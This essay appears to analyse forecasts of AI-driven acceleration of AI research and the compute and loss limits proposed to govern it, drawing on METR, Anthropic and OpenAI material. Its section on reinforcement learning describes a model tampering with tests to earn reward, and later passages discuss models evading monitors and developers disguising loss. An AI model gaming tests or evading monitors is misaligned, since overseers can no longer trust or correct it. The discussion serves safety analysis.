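In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled what happens once AI can do all AI research. Their result depends mainly on four quantities: how much progress speeds up when AI takes over, the value of r, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much is lost when many AI workers do research in parallel. The last matters because ten times as many researchers make less than ten times as much progress in a month if some have to wait for others' results.

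Forethought's summary gives about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes growth in compute, although all the gains in the scenario come from software. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, three years of progress is about 3.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If that progress took less than a year, developers moving at the average speed would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in less than seven months.

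This forecast applies only after full automation. If the warning comes earlier, developers cross the first part of the gap more slowly. Davidson and Houlden also describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

They hold the number of chips fixed, and compute for experiments is not among the four quantities, so a shortage of it can appear only indirectly, for instance as a smaller initial speed-up. Eth and Davidson (2025) had considered the problem directly in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They examined two obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the compute that large experiments need, and concluded that AI researchers could possibly work around both.

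### Whitfill and Cunningham's test

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, with seven other economists, conclude that the feedback could already drive an acceleration without any growth in human labour or compute if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

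The first is the return to research. The paper sets this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. The second is the effect of efficiency on ability. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 15 points per order of magnitude. The third is the effect of ability on research effort. Given the first two values, each extra point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

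Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper describes this estimate as very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56, well short of 1.

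A loop of that strength can still shorten the lead time. It would die out if staff and compute stopped growing, but while they grow, AI amplifies their effect. If the value stayed at 0.56, algorithms would in the long run improve more than twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as they would from growth in staff and compute alone.

The first number is also very uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess for general ability. At that threshold, Anthropic's 9% would be enough, but a twofold gain in productivity (about 4% per point) would not. The paper also predicts that the effect of each extra point will grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

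In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Whitfill and Cunningham's paper treats experimental compute as a separate input to research, so the effect of adding AI labour depends heavily on whether labour can replace that compute. Suppose AI gives a developer ten times as much research labour but no more chips. If labour and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research effort might rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, research effort might not rise at all.

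Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether researchers need larger experiments as the final training runs grow. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips. If researchers must test ideas near frontier scale, each test needs more compute as models grow.

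Compute can also limit what new algorithms achieve after researchers have found them. As an extreme example of gains that depend on scale, the paper gives the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is ability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. Ability then grows as T<sup>2</sup>. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take about 30 months, however many algorithms AI invented. The paper doesn't claim that real algorithms behave like this.

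AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two stages of training each take half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. The paper predicts "growth spurts" of this kind because AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, as with code that makes models run faster, and less with the design of new architectures. One spurt may still be enough to close a small gap.

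### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the work. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

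METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

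METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. Lifland and colleagues likewise interpret the assessment to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

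Compute growth did not speed up, so a doubling of the overall rate of progress means that algorithmic progress more than doubled. Suppose Anthropic's compute grew fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) and its algorithms improved threefold (0.48), for a total of 1.18. If scores rise linearly with orders of magnitude of effective compute, progress twice as fast requires 2.35 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms must then provide 1.65 of these, about three and a half times as much as before. The threefold speed-up in the two-order example is close to what METR's central estimate implies for Anthropic, although part of Anthropic's speed-up has causes other than AI.

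Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. One would need these figures to estimate r. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

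The redactions matter most for predicting the future pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe,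 but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much its researchers use AI, which is an input to progress rather than progress itself. Until June 2026, coding agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher, who had used agents only modestly in January, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

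If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, research labour would have roughly quadrupled. OpenAI's other figures suggest an agent's hour is worth less. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more compute, so we can't credit the increase to agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures do.

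Anthropic similarly reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that this implies researchers have become more than twice as productive. If coding took half their time before AI, then under a standard assumption about how far coding and other work can replace each other, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

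The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. One reader of Kwa's post said agents let their team test more product ideas, but good ideas turned up about as often as before, which would mean the extra code is worth less. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if researchers are 2.8 times as productive, research speeds up by less than that, because it also needs compute.

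### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, allows a more direct comparison between people and AI. By some measures, training to the level of GPT-2 has become 700 times as efficient since 2019. Some of the contest's methods, such as Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters during training, have also spread to larger models.

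METR interviewed two frequent contestants and estimated that each further improvement of 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. In July 2026 it reported on six runs in which AI agents tried to improve a record from March without human help. METR then looked for the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would have achieved as much as the agent. The agent achieves more than people for the same money below this budget, and less above it.

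The agents spent more than $10,000, and their horizons were between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to only a 1.2% improvement. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from random variation in training time and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but METR judged these small compared with everything people had spent on the problem.

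One explanation is that agents can find certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, so running an agent twice brings much less than twice the gain. If frontier research works the same way, AI could give developers a burst of progress that fades within a generation of models.

The test doesn't contradict METR's later findings at Anthropic. The agents in the test worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and correct their agents' mistakes. Anthropic's staff also had newer and stronger models. METR's setup was wasteful, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the largest speed-up much. At Anthropic, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

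### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. But steady hiring produces steady progress, so only faster hiring could explain an acceleration. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, no faster than the two- to threefold growth in total staff that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports for leading developers in earlier years. Unless the new staff are unusually good, hiring looks like a weak explanation. Another researcher favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't assess it.

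A single large model may also account for part of the change. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the older trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller and later model, scored 1.0 above it, within the margin of error. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still see a jump with Mythos and no lasting change in speed. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

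The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period and the tests. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Models also already score close to the maximum on many of the tests. All of the tests measure performance on well-specified tasks, and skill at deceiving people could be improving at a different rate.

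I don't expect these explanations to account for all of the acceleration, but they matter for estimating how long it will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each gain in speed bringing the next one sooner. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The table compares three simpler possibilities, starting from progress of 2.35 orders of magnitude a year.

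| What happens next | Gap of 1 order of magnitude | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed returns to its old level after six months | 5.1 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| Speed stays at twice its old level | 5.1 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Speed doubles again every year | 4.5 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The cause of the speed-up makes a difference of almost two years for a gap of four orders of magnitude, but less than a month for a gap of one order of magnitude.

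## Limits set in compute or loss

When developers can get from a warning to dangerous AI in months, a government that starts planning its response only after the warning may finish too late. Governments and companies can instead agree in advance on a limit at which developers must stop or check their models. Lawmakers have so far set such limits in training compute, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed setting them in loss. A limit works only if developers reach it before their models become dangerous, and nobody knows at what level of compute or loss that happens.

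### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers report their training plans and safety tests to the government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
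| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers report critical safety incidents, and large companies also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |

None of these rules forbids anyone to train a larger model. They only decide which models get extra scrutiny.

A model's legal status can depend on what counts as training. By the 6ND rule, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 3% less than the European threshold. But that rule leaves out the compute used for attention and post-training, which could easily put the model over the threshold. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later modifications.

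Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips used. Thresholds also spare small companies, because only expensive runs reach them. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter and then use closer tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

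Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, small models often outperform older, larger ones, and training compute does not reflect gains from tools or longer reasoning. She recommended adjusting the thresholds over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

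The two sides disagree about how well compute works as a filter, though neither wants regulators to rely on it alone. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some effort on tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody does the closer tests that Heim and Koessler rely on.

Evidence from 2026 supports Hooker. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned that relying only on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can miss strong models, since most of that year's Claude models fall below it. He also said that because of reliance on this threshold, the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers.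 McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

A fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive as methods improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer in June 2026 could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run from October 2023, when the US order appeared, with about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Even Anthropic's lower threshold would then be twice as permissive as the US threshold was in October 2023. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year, the equivalent run would take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Anthropic's threshold would be stricter than the US threshold was in 2023.

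McCandlish's figures also matter for international agreements that rely on finding and monitoring large computer clusters. LessWrong user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figures include reinforcement learning. Plan A, one such proposed agreement, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous or may soon become so.

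Nesov estimates that about 17,000 H100 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. That is roughly 0.1% of the computing power of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to look for fairly small clusters. A developer would still need Anthropic's methods to get the same results. Nesov also notes that McCandlish said "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

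### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

A company can also set its checkpoints relative to its last tested model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full round of safety tests when either of two things happened:

- a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to risk
- six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

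Anthropic judged effective compute by a base model's performance on relevant tasks and planned to track it during pretraining on datasets such as code and science. With the exponents from the Chinchilla study, a fourfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth.

The second condition covered progress after pretraining. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no metric for such improvements.

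This kind of trigger requires only that a model that has passed its tests be more than one step away from danger, so no one needs to know where danger lies on an absolute scale. Earlier versions of the policy therefore included a buffer by requiring a passing model to be at least a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. New tests were due after a factor of four, which left a factor of 1.5 in which to complete them.

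If growth is 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms), developers take about six months to cover a factor of four and another 1.8 months to cover the remaining factor of 1.5. If growth is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, these times fall to about three months and less than one month. Version 2.2 allowed about a month for the tests and the decision that followed, so the original buffer would have been too small at the faster pace.

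Anthropic could tell when to run its tests but never managed to measure the buffer reliably, so it did not know how much further it could safely scale after passing them. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and dropped the requirement in October 2024.

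Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger too. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for this.

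The new policy sets one of its thresholds by the speed of progress. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 81-fold a year. Progress that stays at its old pace does not count, even if it would have slowed without AI. Unlike a fixed point on a scale, this threshold reflects that when progress doubles in speed, people have half as much time before the same remaining gap closes.

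Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than before. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. But it now says it cannot commit unilaterally to what it recommends for the whole industry, because if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. A limit shared by all developers would address this problem directly.

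### Pachocki's proposal

When he published OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field would agree. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who called perplexity a natural metric for such limits, and a METR employee who, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone because compute efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration.

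The METR employee's argument is a good one. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for Anthropic in 2026, about 70% of yearly progress (1.65 of 2.35 orders of magnitude) came from algorithms. A cap on compute would not have slowed that part, at least at first. A cap on loss also stops developers from using better algorithms to train better base models.

According to Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Pachocki's post lists four difficulties: comparing developers, the gap between loss and evaluations that people can act on, advances outside pretraining, and the unknown floor.

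They consider the first problem fairly easy to solve, since a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset. Companies would still have to agree to run the test on unreleased base models. Each developer could begin by promising not to go below its own best loss, which requires no comparison, but this would commit a developer that was behind to staying there. Compute is easier to compare, though equal compute doesn't mean equal ability. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's efficiency, a shared limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would let Anthropic build a stronger model than its competitors could.

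It is harder to dismiss the objection that these limits are far removed from evaluations of what a model can do. A regulator can't tell from a model's loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code whether it can break into a company's network. Larsen and colleagues reply that this matters only for deciding when to impose a limit, and they would impose one now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. Their reply doesn't help someone who wants to let developers continue for another year and then stop, because that person has to predict what models will be able to do at a loss nobody has reached. Compute limits have the same problem, since nothing we know of happens at exactly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

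The unknown floor does not matter for a limit at today's loss either, but it could make a later limit useless. OpenAI's best model has a loss of 0.732. If the floor were 0.70, no model could ever reach a limit of 0.69, while reinforcement learning kept making models more capable. A limit on compute would not have this problem, because compute has no such floor.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan wrote his reply with a particular danger in mind, AI that improves itself without human oversight. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which are described in another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training to worsen the loss without making the model worse.

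A developer could raise a model's measured loss with little effort, for example by multiplying all of its probabilities by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would raise the loss by up to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which could lift GPT-6.2 Astra from 0.761 to about 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's 0.876. The most probable next token would stay the same at every step, and anyone who knew about the change could undo it.

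An auditor would notice this immediately. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about subtler methods, such as training data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to reverse. They suggest that auditors read the training code, inspect the data and train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A developer might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make the loss hard to compare with earlier values.

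Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. That seems reasonable for a few companies that give auditors full access, but much less reasonable for a developer that doesn't want to be caught. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge compliance, and Larsen and colleagues support the idea on the assumption that a reasonable third party would.

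Compute is harder to disguise because the chips have to perform the operations. However, a developer can move operations outside the legal definition. In the earlier example of synthetic data, a rule that counted only the compute for training the smaller model, and not for generating the text it was trained on, would miss 77% of the total.

### The shift towards reinforcement learning

The other two drawbacks Kaplan lists concern reinforcement learning. The first is that loss does not reflect the progress reinforcement learning brings. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

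Larsen and colleagues accept this but conclude only that the proposal is incomplete. A loss cap would still slow one source of progress. Ivanov found that, among open-weight models, ability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best models' ability. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter AI despite the cap. They think a lasting slowdown would eventually need other limits too.

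His remaining objection is more serious because it implies that a cap could do harm. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, he considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. For example, if a coding environment rewards any program that passes its tests, a model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests, and more training then teaches it to do so more reliably.

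Calling the proposal incomplete does not answer Kaplan's question, which is whether models built under a loss cap would behave worse at the same level of ability. Larsen and colleagues, who wrote two days before Kaplan, ask whether the cap would slow progress.

One argument for the cap is that models with a higher loss reason less well without a written chain of thought. A model that gains its ability from reinforcement learning on an older base model may therefore have to write out more of its plans, where people can read them. Such a model might misbehave more often but be easier to catch. Developers could test this by comparing equally capable models, some with a lower loss and others with more reinforcement learning, and measuring how often they misbehave and how often monitors detect it.

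A limit on pretraining compute alone would have the same problem, because it would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A limit on all training compute would not favour either stage, but it would give developers more reason to spend on longer reasoning and better tools, which the limit would not count.

### The overhang behind a cap

While a cap holds, researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep buying chips. The unused methods and chips form an *overhang*, which allows a sudden jump in capability once someone lifts or breaks the cap. Lorica reports that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues add that unused methods can leak or be stolen, which would speed up developers outside the agreement.

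Suppose the warning point is 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, the danger point is 1 order of magnitude away, and developers advance by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. The table compares outcomes with no cap and with a one-year cap, assuming that each training run after the cap takes three months and that post-training doesn't improve.

| What developers do | Warning point | Danger point | Lead time |
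|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without a cap | Month 5 | Month 10 | 5 months |
| Lift the cap completely after a year | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |
| Allow a fourfold increase after a year, then test for six months before the next run | Month 15 | Month 24 | 9 months |

How a cap ends can matter as much as how long it lasts. In the second row, the cap delays danger by five months but removes the lead time, because the first model after the cap passes the warning and danger points at once. In the third row, the first new model advances by only 0.6 orders of magnitude, so it passes the warning point but not the danger point.

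Larsen and colleagues similarly reply that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that there is no jump if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. They also note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that move chips away from capabilities research can later move them back, and companies that delay releases accumulate finished models. A loss cap creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on overall ability would, because developers can go on using improvements in post-training. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

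A hard cap on training compute would also create an overhang, though mostly of chips, because developers could use better algorithms immediately. In the example, a year under such a cap would create an overhang of 0.70 orders of magnitude instead of 1.18. The thresholds in current law create almost no overhang, because they don't stop anyone from training.

### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan would keep loss and also track three other things: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A measure of overall ability would have caught o3. The ability to evade monitoring is a much more direct measure of how close a model is to being dangerous than loss or compute, and the speed of AI research affects how long any remaining gap will last.

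What a model can do is harder to measure than its training compute or loss. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Developers also can't test what a trained model does until they have built it, but they can monitor the loss during pretraining and stop the run when it reaches the limit.

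Larsen and colleagues likewise see a loss limit as one possible part of a larger set of rules. They think it would help even on its own, though less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan's measures could also help people decide when to lift the limit. Pachocki wants each limit to stay in place until people can monitor AI well enough. One way to check this is to test whether models can evade their monitors.
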